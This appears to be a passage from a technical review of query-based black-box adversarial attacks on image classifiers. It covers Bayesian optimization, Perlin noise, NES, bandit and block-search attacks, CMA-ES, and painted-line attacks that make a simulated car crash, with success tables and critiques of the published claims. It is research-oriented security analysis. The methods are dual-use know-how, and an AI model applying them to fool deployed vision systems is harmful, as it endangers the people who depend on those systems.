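Bayesian optimization was compared with random sampling of points that used almost the whole budget. Bayesian optimization was limited to 50 queries and random sampling to 500, and a failure by either method counted as 500 queries. Against a neural network with C = 10, Bayesian optimization averaged 16 queries and random sampling more than 400. An average of 16 means that at most 3% of the Bayesian optimization runs failed.

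The gain is large, but the baseline was weak. It drew each random point independently of the earlier ones, so it could not build on a partial success as ordinary random search does. It also changed all 55 numbers at once, so each could change by only 0.18 on average. The experiment shows that an attacker should use the filter's scores, but not that this requires a Gaussian process. The attack also changed the 55 numbers directly, without writing an email that would produce them.

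Co (2017) tested the method in many more dimensions in a master's thesis at Imperial College London, *Bayesian Optimization for Black-Box Evasion of Machine Learning Systems*. The attacks targeted classifiers of MNIST digits and could change any of the 784 pixels. Each attack made 30 random queries and then up to 50 guided ones, while the random baseline made up to 80. Co also tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one gradient step with full access to the model.

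| Images fooled out of 100 | L1 limit 60 | L1 limit 120 | L1 limit 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, Bayesian | 11 | 68 | 99 |
| Convolutional network, random | 1 | 13 | 32 |
| Convolutional network, FGSM | 14 | 48 | 62 |
| Logistic regression, Bayesian | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Logistic regression, random | 53 | 81 | 84 |
| Logistic regression, FGSM | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Random forest, Bayesian | 89 | 93 | 96 |
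| Random forest, random | 86 | 90 | 92 |

Random noise alone fooled the random forest on most images, so attacking it hardly required an optimizer. On the convolutional network, however, Bayesian optimization tripled the success rate at the highest limit, even though it searched 784 dimensions with only 80 queries.

Co's explanation is that a classifier's output depends on only a few directions in the input space, which makes the problem easier than the number of pixels suggests. The type of noise may also have helped. The Bayesian perturbations resembled salt-and-pepper noise, with large changes to scattered pixels, while the random baseline used uniform noise. At an L1 limit of 150, uniform noise over the whole image has an L2 norm of about 6.2. Switching 150 pixels between black and white gives an L2 norm of 12.2 at the same limit, so random salt-and-pepper noise would have been a better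 baseline.

Co also suggests that Bayesian optimization could reveal adversarial examples that even the strongest attackers with full access miss. Its better result than FGSM is poor evidence for this, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, as PGD does under an L-infinity limit. Under an L1 limit, an attack works better if it concentrates the change on the pixels with the largest gradients and takes more than one step.

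Co also reduced the 784 dimensions to between 15 and 75 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. This made the attack much less effective, and it fooled the convolutional network on only 3 of 100 images at an L1 size of about 125. Evidently the network was not weak in the directions that distinguish one digit from another, so the smaller space left out most of the useful perturbations.

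### Four settings for a whole image

Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, found a much better small search space in procedural noise. Film-makers and game designers use this noise to generate textures such as clouds or marble from a formula with a few settings.

Perlin noise starts with random slopes at the points of a grid and interpolates smoothly between them. If p is the resulting function, the perturbation at pixel (a, b) is

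S(a, b) = Σ_{n=1}^{Ω} p(a · 2ⁿ⁻¹/λ₁, b · 2ⁿ⁻¹/λ₂)
G(a, b) = sin(2πφ · S(a, b))

The wavelengths λ₁ and λ₂ stretch the pattern horizontally and vertically. Ω is the number of copies added together, each twice as fine as the last. The sine turns the smooth result into bands, and φ controls how narrow they are. Gabor noise scatters copies of a small striped patch over the image. Its four settings are the patch's width, the spacing and direction of its stripes, and the number of directions to mix.

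The attack limits the pattern to a radius of 16/255, or about 0.063. To test the patterns without an optimizer, Co and colleagues drew 1,000 random settings for each type and added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Inception v3 misclassified 57.7% of the photographs with the median Perlin pattern, 49.1% with the median Gabor pattern, and 27.0% with random noise. It misclassified 22.3% without any noise. If the noise corrected none of those mistakes, the median Perlin pattern fooled the network on about 46% of the images it had classified correctly.

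After showing how strong random patterns were, the researchers used Bayesian optimization to choose the settings for each image separately. They compared it with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that here had to estimate gradients with respect to the four settings, and with the bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which searches a far larger space. The success rates below include only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

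| Attack on Inception v3 | Query limit | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, random settings | 1,000 | 91.6% | 36.3 |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 86.5% | 70.1 |
| Gabor, random settings | 1,000 | 86.1% | 62.2 |
| Gabor, Bayesian | 1,000 | 83.6% | 10.9 |
| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 |
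| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 |

With the same limit of 1,000 queries, the optimizer raised the success rate by only 1.2 percentage points for Perlin noise and lowered it by 2.5 for Gabor noise. Nearly all of the attack's strength therefore came from the search space. L-BFGS did worse than random settings on Perlin noise because it often got stuck at poor local optima and had to restart.

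Bayesian optimization saved queries, though the fivefold saving that Co and colleagues report is probably too high. They estimated how many queries random settings needed by dividing 1,000 by the number of patterns that fooled the classifier on each image, rather than counting the queries. If only one pattern worked, the estimate is 1,000 queries, but trying the patterns in random order would find it after about 500 on average. This method can overstate the average by up to a factor of two, so the true saving for Perlin noise was between about 2.6 and 5 times.

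Even some of that may not be due to the surrogate's predictions about a particular image. If a typical random pattern fools the network on 46% of images, many attacks end before the surrogate has any data.

Co and colleagues also claim a hundredfold improvement over the bandit attack, because their attack averaged 8.4 queries and the bandit attack averaged 888. But the bandit attack's average includes hard images on which the noise patterns fail. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the bandit attack fooled more images than Perlin noise did. Perlin noise's four settings cannot express every useful perturbation, and its success rate barely rose when the limit went from 100 to 1,000 queries.

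In another experiment, the researchers searched for a single pattern that would cause errors on as many images as possible. The optimizer evaluated each candidate on a training set of 50 to 500 images, and the researchers then tested the best one on the 5,000 photographs. The optimized Perlin patterns caused errors on 70.2% to 72.9% of them. Of the 1,000 random patterns, the best reached 73.2%, and 2% reached at least 70.2%. Bayesian optimization converged within 100 evaluations, and an attacker who drew 100 random patterns would expect about two to reach at least 70.2%. The attacker would still have to identify those two on the training set, but Bayesian optimization offered little improvement over random sampling.

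Co and colleagues point out that the patterns resemble universal perturbations generated by an earlier method that had full access to the network. Universal perturbations fool a network on many different images.

### Painted lines and a simulated car

In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), Boloor, Garimella and colleagues painted black lines on the road in the CARLA driving simulator to make a car leave its lane or crash. The car's neural network turned camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. Avoiding gradients makes more sense here because each steering decision changes what the camera sees next, so a gradient attack would have to differentiate through the simulator as well as the network.

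One line has two parameters, its position and its angle. A pair of parallel lines adds the gap between them, and two independent lines have four parameters. An earlier paper from the group, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and Gill, 2019), had shown that painted lines were highly effective on right turns and less so on straight roads. The later work added Bayesian optimization because a grid search takes much longer as the number of parameters grows. The researchers count 375 simulations for one line and 12,960 for two independent lines. They estimate that the larger search would take 45 days, but at 20 to 40 seconds per simulation it would take three to six days, so 45 is probably a misprint for 4.5.

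The Bayesian search began with 400 random simulations and then chose 600 more by expected improvement. On right turns, left turns and straight roads alike, it found more successful patterns in 1,000 simulations than random or grid search did.

How well it worked depended heavily on the score. Boloor and colleagues tried three and recorded what happened in the 600 guided simulations:

| Score to maximize | Right turn, collisions | Straight road, collisions | Left turn, entered opposite lane |
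|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of steering angles in the chosen direction | 9.5% | 0% | 81.8% |
| Distance from the normal path | 24.0% | 2.5% | 35.4% |
| Total absolute change in steering | 95.2% | 7.5% | 99.8% |

With the same optimizer, a better score produced ten times as many collisions on a right turn. The sum of steering angles can miss a successful attack because the angles may cancel out if the car swerves one way and then corrects itself. Summing absolute changes avoids this cancellation.

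Once a guided search finds a pattern that works, it tends to try similar ones, so the 95.2% does not mean that almost any line causes a crash. An attacker needs only one working pattern, and a grid of 375 parallel-line patterns already included some that caused collisions on right turns. Bayesian optimization was more useful on straight roads, where successful patterns were rarer.

In one successful attack on a right turn, the network steered 0.18 to the left instead of 0.58 to the right. When the researchers traced which parts of the image most influenced the steering, the painted lines stood out much as the kerb does on an ordinary left turn. They conclude that the network probably mistook the lines for a kerb and steered away from it.

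Boloor and colleagues also tried to hijack the car by making it take a different route through a junction without leaving its lane or hitting anything. This time, the search minimized the difference between the car's steering and the steering needed for the attacker's route. Success rates ranged from 25.9% for making a right-turning car go straight to 1.4% for making it turn left, except that no pattern made a car going straight turn left. They ran all of these tests in the simulator, which places the paint exactly as the optimizer specifies.

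## Tiles, corners and evolution strategies, 2018 and 2019

Painted lines and procedural noise have so few parameters that random settings often work, but so few parameters cannot produce most perturbations. To get closer to the strength of PGD, an attacker has to search thousands of parameters, which is too many for an ordinary Gaussian process. The earliest attacks of 2018 and 2019 searched every pixel. By the end of 2019, the best attacks searched blocks or tiles and favoured changes close to ±ε.

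### A gradient from random noise

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, attacked Inception v3 with natural evolution strategies (NES). The method doesn't try to raise the score of a single image x. It surrounds x with a cloud of noisy copies, z = x + σu, where u is a standard Gaussian vector, and tries to raise the cloud's average score:

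J(x) = ∫ F(z) π(z | x) dz

F is the score, such as the probability of the target class, and π is the density of the cloud. To improve J, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to x. Only π depends on x, and ∇π = π · ∇log π, so

∇J(x) = ∫ F(z) ∇π(z | x) dz = E[F(z) · ∇log π(z | x)]

The attacker chose π and can differentiate it by hand. For a Gaussian, log π is a constant minus ‖z − x‖²/(2σ²), and its gradient is (z − x)/σ² = u/σ. This gives

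∇J(x) = (1/σ) · E[F(x + σu) · u]

The classifier's own gradient has disappeared from the formula, and an average over a sample of noisy copies can replace the expectation. Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in mirrored pairs:

g = 1/(2nσ) · Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

The mirroring matters because σ is only 0.001. Without it, each sample for an image with a score of 0.70 would add about 700 times a random vector to the sum. In a mirrored pair, the 0.70 cancels, leaving only the difference between the two scores. A difference of 0.002 adds the pair's direction u to the sum, and a difference of −0.0005 adds −0.25 times u.

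This is an evolution strategy because x is a parent, the noisy copies are its offspring, and the next parent depends on how well each of them scored. But for small σ, the difference between a pair's scores is almost exactly 2σ times the slope of F in the direction u. The sum therefore combines the slopes in n random directions, which on average gives the gradient of F. The attack uses noise of 0.001 per pixel and a radius of 0.05, so it is well within the range where this approximation holds. Ilyas and colleagues consider it closer to gradient methods than to evolutionary algorithms. The offspring are used only to estimate the gradient, and the attack itself is PGD with g in place of the true gradient. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes a related attack, NATTACK, which looks for a distribution of adversarial examples.

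Each estimate uses 50 queries to sample 25 directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions. Its cosine similarity with the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The attack still works because, over many steps, the estimates' independent errors partly cancel while their small correct components add up. The median targeted attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps, and 99.2% of attacks succeeded within a limit of a million queries.

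GenAttack needed a median of 11,081 queries on the same network at the same radius. Alzantot and colleagues compared this with a median of 14,737 for NES, but Ilyas and colleagues report a lower figure for NES, which nearly eliminates GenAttack's advantage.

NES also works with less information. Google's Cloud Vision service returns scores for only a few labels, so an attacker who starts from the original image may not see the target class. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to resemble a photograph of skiers, using NES to keep "dog" among the labels. The result looked like the skiers, with no pixel value more than 0.1 from the skiers photograph, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. On Inception v3, a version given only the top class and its probability succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

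### Memory and tiles

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. They concluded that reducing the number of queries further would require prior knowledge, and they found two kinds. Successive gradients during an attack are similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet NES estimates each from scratch. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, which is the reason for using tiles.

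Their bandit attack takes its name from a type of problem in which a player chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. It keeps a running guess v at the gradient and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction and make two variants of v, one shifted along it and one shifted the opposite way.
2. Move the image slightly along each variant and query the classifier both times.
3. Shift v towards the variant that raised the loss more, in proportion to the difference.
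4. Move the image along the updated v.

Each round takes two queries, compared with 50 for NES. To add tiles, the attack stores one number per tile in v and enlarges v before each query, much as GenAttack enlarges its low-resolution noise.

The researchers tested the attack with and without tiles. The averages below cover only the images on which NES also succeeded, so they are comparable.

| Attack on Inception v3 | L-infinity failures | L-infinity queries | L2 failures | L2 queries |
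|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit attack, memory only | 11.6% | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,421 |
| Bandit attack, memory and tiles | 4.6% | 703 | 15.5% | 999 |

Adding memory to the optimizer cut the queries by 30% under the L-infinity norm and 18% under L2. Changing the search space by adding tiles cut them by a further 42% and 59%, respectively. The table has no row for NES with tiles, so it doesn't show how much tiles alone would have reduced the queries.

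### Why PGD ends at corners

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, by Moon, An and Song, shrinks the search space in a different way. If the loss were linear with gradient g, the best perturbation would maximize

Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ  subject to  −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

Each term depends on only one entry of δ, so the best choice is +ε wherever the gradient is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. The solution is a corner, except at pixels that reach 0 or 1 first. PGD solves a problem of this kind at every step, using the gradient at the current image.

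A neural network's loss is not linear, so its true maximum may not be at a corner. Moon and colleagues therefore ran PGD to convergence on CIFAR-10 and looked at the perturbations. Most entries were at plus or minus ε, and ImageNet gave similar results. PGD's update rule contributes to this because it moves every pixel by the same amount however small the gradient is, so a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit in a few steps.

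Searching only the corners still leaves 2ᵈ combinations, but it needs neither a gradient nor a step size.

### Flipping blocks

Moon and colleagues search the corners with a greedy method that starts with large blocks:

1. Divide a 256×256 perturbation into blocks of 32×32 pixels in each colour channel, which makes 192 blocks, and set them all to −ε.
2. Measure how much the loss would rise if each block changed to +ε, and rank the blocks by this gain.
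3. Measure the top block's gain again, since earlier flips may have changed it. If it still beats the gain recorded for the next block, flip it. Otherwise, return it to the list with its new gain. Stop when the best gain is no longer positive.
4. Go through the flipped blocks in the same way and change back any that would now do better at −ε.
5. Split every block into four and repeat.

The attack handles 64 blocks at a time so that it can start flipping before it has measured every block. It enlarges the perturbation to fit the image.

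Step 3 saves queries by not remeasuring every block after each flip. If flips had diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, an old gain could never be lower than the current one, so step 3 would always choose the best block. Moon and colleagues show that this property does not hold in general. In their two-pixel counterexample, raising the second pixel adds 0.57 to the loss if the first is at −ε and 1.43 if the first is at +ε. They prove a weaker guarantee that depends on how badly the property fails, and otherwise rely on experiments.

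They tested untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with 10,000 queries per image:

| Success rate | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with full access | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Block search | 81.3% | 95.9% | 98.5% |
| Bandit attack | 72.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% |
| NES | 48.2% | 74.8% | 80.3% |

At ε = 0.05, the block search averaged 722 queries, with a median of 237. Ranking all 192 blocks at the coarsest level takes 192 queries before any repeated measurements, so for about half the images the attack probably never moved on to smaller blocks. Those images have adversarial examples made of a few dozen large coloured squares.

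At ε = 0.01, the block search fails on almost a fifth of the images, while PGD fails on one in 200. So adversarial examples exist for most of the images where the black-box attacks fail to find one within 10,000 queries.

In targeted attacks limited to 100,000 queries, the block search succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 7,485 queries, and NES succeeded on 99.7% with an average of 16,284. The bandit attack, which had clearly beaten NES in the untargeted tests, succeeded on 92.3% with an average of 26,421. Ilyas and colleagues had not published targeted settings for the bandit attack, so Moon and colleagues tuned it themselves. The block search has only one setting, the initial block size, and varying it changed the results little.

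### Making the problem fit an evolution strategy

Moon and colleagues changed both the search space and the optimizer. Meunier and colleagues instead ran several existing optimizers on tiles, using Nevergrad, Facebook's library of gradient-free methods. Most of these optimizers are designed to search all real numbers, so the researchers rewrote the problem in two ways.

The continuous version passes each number through the hyperbolic tangent:

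perturbation = ε · tanh(τ)

The change stays between −ε and +ε for any τ. It is 76% of the radius at τ = 1 and 96% at τ = 2, and it reaches a corner only when τ is infinite.

The discrete version uses only corners. Each tile has two numbers, a and b, and receives +ε with probability

P(+ε) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and −ε otherwise. This is the softmax function, which GenAttack uses to choose parents. The optimizer adjusts a and b, and every query draws a new pattern from the resulting probabilities. As a − b grows, the tile settles on +ε.

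Both versions put good solutions at or near infinity, so the search must be able to take large steps. This favours the (1+1) evolution strategy, which has one parent and one child, when its mutations come from a Cauchy distribution instead of a Gaussian. About 30% of Cauchy draws are beyond ±2, where the tanh is within 4% of a corner, compared with 5% of Gaussian draws. On a 50×50 grid of tiles, replacing Gaussian noise with Cauchy noise raised the success rate from 92.8% to 97.3%.

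### How CMA-ES adapts

CMA-ES samples from a Gaussian cloud, as NES does, but the cloud can change size and shape. Each generation begins with λ candidates:

x_k = m + σ · y_k, with y_k drawn from N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the step size, and the covariance matrix C sets the cloud's shape. The algorithm ranks the candidates by score and updates all three.

**Centre.** The new m is a weighted average of the best half of the candidates:

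m ← Σᵢ wᵢ · x_{i:λ}

The notation i:λ means the candidate ranked i-th, and better candidates get larger weights. The update depends only on the ranking, so one candidate with a very large score cannot dominate it, as can happen in NES.

**Covariance.** C moves a little towards the directions that worked:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · p pᵀ + c_μ · Σᵢ wᵢ · y_{i:λ} y_{i:λ}ᵀ

The last term comes from the best candidates in the current generation. If they tend to raise two tiles together, the product of those two entries is positive, and the cloud stretches in the direction that raises both. The vector p is the evolution path, a sum of the centre's recent moves in which older moves count less. It stretches the cloud in the direction the centre has been moving. The learning rates c₁ and c_μ control how fast C changes.

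**Step size.** A second path, p_σ, adjusts σ:

σ ← σ · exp((c_σ/d_σ) · (‖p_σ‖ / E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1))

σ grows when successive moves point the same way, because the path is then longer than random moves would make it, and shrinks when the moves cancel each other. c_σ is a learning rate, and d_σ dampens changes in σ.

According to Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, the cloud should match the contours of the function, becoming long in directions where the function is flat and narrow where it is steep. On a quadratic function, the ideal C is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, up to a constant factor. CMA-ES then resembles Newton's method, which uses second derivatives, but CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates. A diagonal version, which needs less computation, learns a separate scale for each entry but no relationships between entries.

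### Results on ImageNet

Meunier and colleagues attacked Inception v3 at ε = 0.05, using 10,000 images for the untargeted test and 1,000 for the targeted one. They also reran the block search and the bandit attack. All the attacks below except the block search use a 50×50 grid of tiles, and the query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Average queries | Median queries | Targeted success | Average queries | Median queries |
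|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 259 | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 191 | 94.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 |
| (1+1) with Cauchy noise | 97.3% | 510 | 63 | 83.2% | 9,789 | 6,049 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners only | 97.4% | 485 | 38 | 64.2% | 8,957 | 4,619 |
| Block search | 98.4% | 702 | 222 | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| Bandit attack | 95.1% | 995 | 249 | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |

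CMA-ES had the highest success rate in the untargeted test and used 10% fewer queries on average than the block search, though its median query count was higher. In the targeted test, both always succeeded, and CMA-ES used 7% fewer queries. Meunier and colleagues claim larger savings in their abstract, of 90 and 800 queries, which match a comparison with the averages that Moon and colleagues had published. Compared with Meunier and colleagues' own rerun of the block search, the savings are 72 and 522 queries.

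Switching from the cross-entropy loss used in these tests to a margin loss made more difference than that, cutting the untargeted average for CMA-ES from 630 queries to 491. At a smaller radius, ε = 0.01, the lead of CMA-ES over the block search nearly disappeared, with success rates of 80.4% and 80.3%.

With a 30×30 grid, the continuous attacks needed somewhat fewer queries but failed more often. The success rate fell by 0.3 percentage points for CMA-ES and by 2.1 for the (1+1) strategy.

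Other optimizers did much worse with the same 50×50 tiles and the same tanh. Differential evolution, the optimizer behind the one-pixel attack, succeeded on 76.0% of images. Drawing every candidate independently succeeded on 38.2%. Powell's method, a classical optimizer that searches along one direction at a time, succeeded on 7.3% because its initial phase uses a number of queries proportional to the number of tiles.

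When the search is restricted to corners, the success rate of diagonal CMA-ES in the targeted test falls from 94.0% to 64.2%. A more likely cause than the restriction itself is that the softmax version draws a new random pattern for every query. The same a and b can score well once and badly the next time, which makes it harder to rank candidates. Meunier and colleagues attribute a smaller drop in the untargeted test to the restricted search space, but the block search also uses only corners and always succeeded, although it had the option of smaller blocks.

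### One random pattern is often enough

Before running any optimizer, Meunier and colleagues tried single random patterns, setting each tile to +ε or −ε with equal probability. These often fooled the classifier on the first query. They plotted the success rate against the number of tiles for three networks and four radii between 0.01 and 0.1, and the same number of tiles worked best in every case. Inception v3 was more resistant than ResNet50 or VGG16. The researchers suggest that its parallel filters of several sizes may weaken the effect of patterns at any one scale.

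With a 30×30 grid, the corners-only attack on VGG16 succeeded on 99.5% of images, with a median of two queries. The first two queries are random patterns, so at least one of them worked on about half of the images. A single random pattern must therefore succeed on at least a quarter of images on average.

On Inception v3, the same attack took a median of 20 queries. It searches 5,400 numbers, two for each of 2,700 tiles. For a search of that size, CMA-ES by default tests 29 candidates before its first update. If the experiment used that default, half of the attack's successes, or about 49% of all the images, came before CMA-ES had used any scores to update its search.

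Low medians like this therefore measure how vulnerable the network is to coarse random patterns and are weak evidence of how well CMA-ES works. CMA-ES helped with the other half of the images, raising the success rate to 97.7%.

Corners also help by making the first guesses as strong as possible. A standard Gaussian draw passed through the tanh gives a typical change of only about 63% of the radius. With the same 30×30 grid, 10,000 independent draws of this kind per image fooled Inception v3 on only 37.9% of images, while at most 20 random patterns at full strength did better. The L-infinity version of Square Attack later also started from a random full-strength pattern of vertical stripes.

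### Could CMA-ES learn a shape?

The covariance matrix is what distinguishes CMA-ES from simpler strategies, but with 7,500 tile values it has 28 million separate entries to learn. A budget of 10,000 queries supplies 10,000 scores. The default learning rates are correspondingly cautious. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) gives the formulas, and the values for this problem follow from them:

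| Quantity | Value for d = 7,500 |
|---|---|
| Candidates per generation, λ = 4 + ⌊3 ln d⌋ | 30 |
| Effective number of parents, μ_w = 1 / Σ wᵢ² | 8.6 |
| c₁ = 2 / ((d + 1)² + μ_w) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| c_μ = 2(μ_w − 2 + 1/μ_w) / ((d + 2)² + μ_w) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Generations in 10,000 queries | 333 |
| Share of C replaced after 333 generations | 0.009% |

The cloud therefore stays almost round. The share of the matrix replaced slightly understates the possible effect, because the evolution path concentrates its influence in one direction. But even if the path had its typical length and pointed the same way in all 333 generations, the cloud would widen by only about 4% in that direction. A targeted attack that used all 100,000 queries would still replace less than 0.1% of the matrix.

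The step size, σ, hardly adapts either. Its learning rate is about 0.0014, so even if the evolution path were twice its expected length throughout, σ would grow by only 60% in 333 generations, and the average untargeted attack lasted 21 generations.

This is an inference from default settings. Meunier and colleagues say they kept Nevergrad's defaults, but they do not report how the covariance changed. In a later version of the library's source code published by Facebook, the default population is 4 + ⌊3 ln d⌋, and the search starts at zero with a step size of 1 and a full covariance matrix. The 2019 version may have differed, but the learning rates would have to be thousands of times higher to change the conclusion.

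The comparison with diagonal CMA-ES supports the view that learning the shape of the search distribution was not the key to full CMA-ES's success. The diagonal version has only 7,500 scales to learn and, in its standard form, learns about 2,500 times faster, so it could replace about a fifth of its initial values in 10,000 queries. Despite this advantage, it succeeded on 94.0% of the targeted attacks, compared with 100% for full CMA-ES. With only 30 candidates per generation, its estimates of the scales may have been too noisy to help.

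Meunier and colleagues suggest that full CMA-ES wins because it is more precise, but that precision can't come from knowing which tiles should change together. Without that knowledge, CMA-ES samples candidates from a round cloud of nearly constant size and moves the cloud's centre towards the best half of them. This is close to NES with rankings in place of scores and much larger steps.

The centre also drifts towards corners even without selection. Averaging a few random candidates moves each tile's τ by about 0.34 per generation in a random direction, so after 21 generations τ is typically about 1.6 from zero, where the tanh gives 92% of the radius. Selection only has to influence which corner the search drifts towards.

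### An adversarially trained network

Random tiles are less effective against a network trained on PGD examples. Meunier and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 images at a radius of 8/256, with up to 20,000 queries per image. On these images, a 32×32 grid lets every pixel change independently.

| Success rate | 10×10 tiles | 20×20 tiles | 32×32, every pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
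| CMA-ES | 30.4% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 30.5% | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| (1+1) with Cauchy noise | 29.5% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| Bandit attack | 29.1% | 33.8% | 34.8% |

On the coarsest grid, four different optimizers finished within 1.4 percentage points of one another, probably because they had found nearly all the adversarial examples that such large tiles allow. On finer grids, the gaps between them widened, with CMA-ES well ahead. Moving from 20×20 tiles to single pixels brought CMA-ES no benefit and raised its average number of queries from 1,676 to 2,311.

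The block search did slightly better than any of them, with 42% success and an average of 1,130 queries. It can use large blocks where they work and smaller ones elsewhere, whereas the other attacks need a tile size set in advance.

Both the block search and CMA-ES also beat PGD, which succeeded on 36% of the images even though it had full access to the network. In a similar test on a different adversarially trained network, Moon and colleagues reported 48.0% for the block search and 47.2% for PGD. In each case, PGD took only 20 steps, while the black-box attacks could use up to 20,000 queries. More steps or several starting points might have closed the gap, so these results don't establish that the black-box attacks find adversarial examples that gradients miss.

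Moon and colleagues also compared the losses directly on 100 images, running PGD to convergence. Their local search generally reached a slightly higher loss than PGD, and a simpler greedy search reached about the same loss. The small difference is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding, from random restarts, that the loss has many separate peaks of almost equal height.

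## Bayesian optimization over whole-image perturbations, 2019 to 2026

CMA-ES and the other evolution strategies of 2019 searched thousands of tile values but probably learned almost nothing about which tiles should change together. A Gaussian process can in principle extract more information from each query, because each prediction uses all past scores. Bayesian optimization is usually applied to problems with at most about 20 unknowns, though, and even a 14×14 grid of colour tiles has 588. To attack whole images, researchers shrank the search space, gave the surrogate a simpler function to learn, or added information from a substitute network.

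### An ordinary Gaussian process on tiles

Shukla and colleagues made minimal changes to standard Bayesian optimization. Their untargeted, score-based attack searches over patterns on a grid of tiles. Each pattern has between 48 and 972 values, a number tuned separately for each target. The attack queries five random patterns, fits a Gaussian process to the results, and then picks each new pattern by expected improvement. Before every query, it enlarges the pattern to the size of the image and clips it to the perturbation radius.

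They tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, with only 200 queries allowed per image. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by the average number of queries it used when it succeeded.

| Attack | ResNet50 | Inception v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 74.2%, 17 | 81.6%, 13 | 63.0%, 22 |
| Block search | 72.3%, 79 | 70.8%, 80 | 60.2%, 84 |
| Bandit attack | 56.6%, 44 | 66.4%, 40 | 62.1%, 45 |
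| NES | 15.2%, 152 | 20.3%, 152 | 16.4%, 152 |

On Inception v3, the Bayesian attack fooled 11 percentage points more images than the block search. On the other two networks, it led the next-best attack by at most two points. Shukla and colleagues emphasize that it used about 80% fewer queries than the block search. Much of that saving comes from the block search measuring 64 blocks before it flips any. Its median of 73 or 74 queries suggests that it often succeeded soon afterwards.

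The Bayesian attack had a median of six queries on all three networks. As printed, the algorithm never stops during its five random queries, so six is the lowest possible count. At least half of its successes therefore came on the surrogate's first query, which was based on only five scores.

Some of the five random starting patterns had probably already fooled the network. Shukla and colleagues draw each tile value from a standard Gaussian and then clip it to ±0.05, which puts 96% of the values at one limit or the other. If their code follows this description, the starting patterns are almost the same as the full-strength random tiles that Meunier and colleagues found so effective. The paper does not include a random search on the same grid, which would have shown how much the surrogate added.

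The attack worked equally well with several rules for choosing the next query, including one that picks the highest predicted score. That rule ignores the prediction's uncertainty, which is the main thing a Gaussian process adds to ordinary regression. This is another reason to doubt that the full Bayesian method mattered at this budget.

On MNIST, coarser grids did better than changing all 784 pixels independently, though a 3×3 grid was too coarse. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a similar low-dimensional search against classifiers that return only a label.

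### Splitting the perturbation into groups

Ru, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack*, took on targeted attacks, where a random pattern rarely works. Their score is the logarithm of the target class's odds, as in GenAttack. The attack repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores of the low-resolution perturbations tried so far.
2. Choose the next perturbation by its upper confidence bound, the predicted mean plus twice the standard deviation.
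3. Enlarge it by interpolation, as GenAttack does, and add it to the image.
4. Query the network and record the score.

The low-resolution grid is 14×14 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet it is 48×48 in each of three colour channels (6,912 numbers in total), and the attack enlarges it first to 96×96 and then to 299×299.

An ordinary Gaussian process has too little data for so many numbers, so Ru and colleagues also tried an additive one. It assumes that the score is a sum of separate functions, each of which depends on its own group of coordinates:

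y(δ) = Σⱼ yⱼ(δ_Aⱼ)
k(δ, δ′) = Σⱼ kⱼ(δ_Aⱼ, δ′_Aⱼ)

Here δ is the low-resolution perturbation, Aⱼ is the j-th group of coordinates, and kⱼ is a kernel for that group alone.

If two perturbations match in six of 12 equally weighted groups and differ greatly in the other six, the additive kernel gives them a correlation of 0.5, because half of its terms are at their maximum. An ordinary kernel depends only on the overall distance and gives almost 0. With the additive kernel, the first perturbation's score therefore helps predict the second's, even though half of the image has changed.

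The additive form also makes it easier to choose the next query, a calculation that itself uses no queries. With ten options in each of 12 groups, a joint search would have to compare 10¹² combinations. If the groups contribute separately, the attacker can find the best option in each group with 120 comparisons and then combine them.

The groups are still large. CIFAR-10's 588 numbers form 12 groups of 49, and ImageNet's 6,912 form 27 groups of 256. Each ImageNet group has more than ten times as many unknowns as a typical Bayesian optimization problem.

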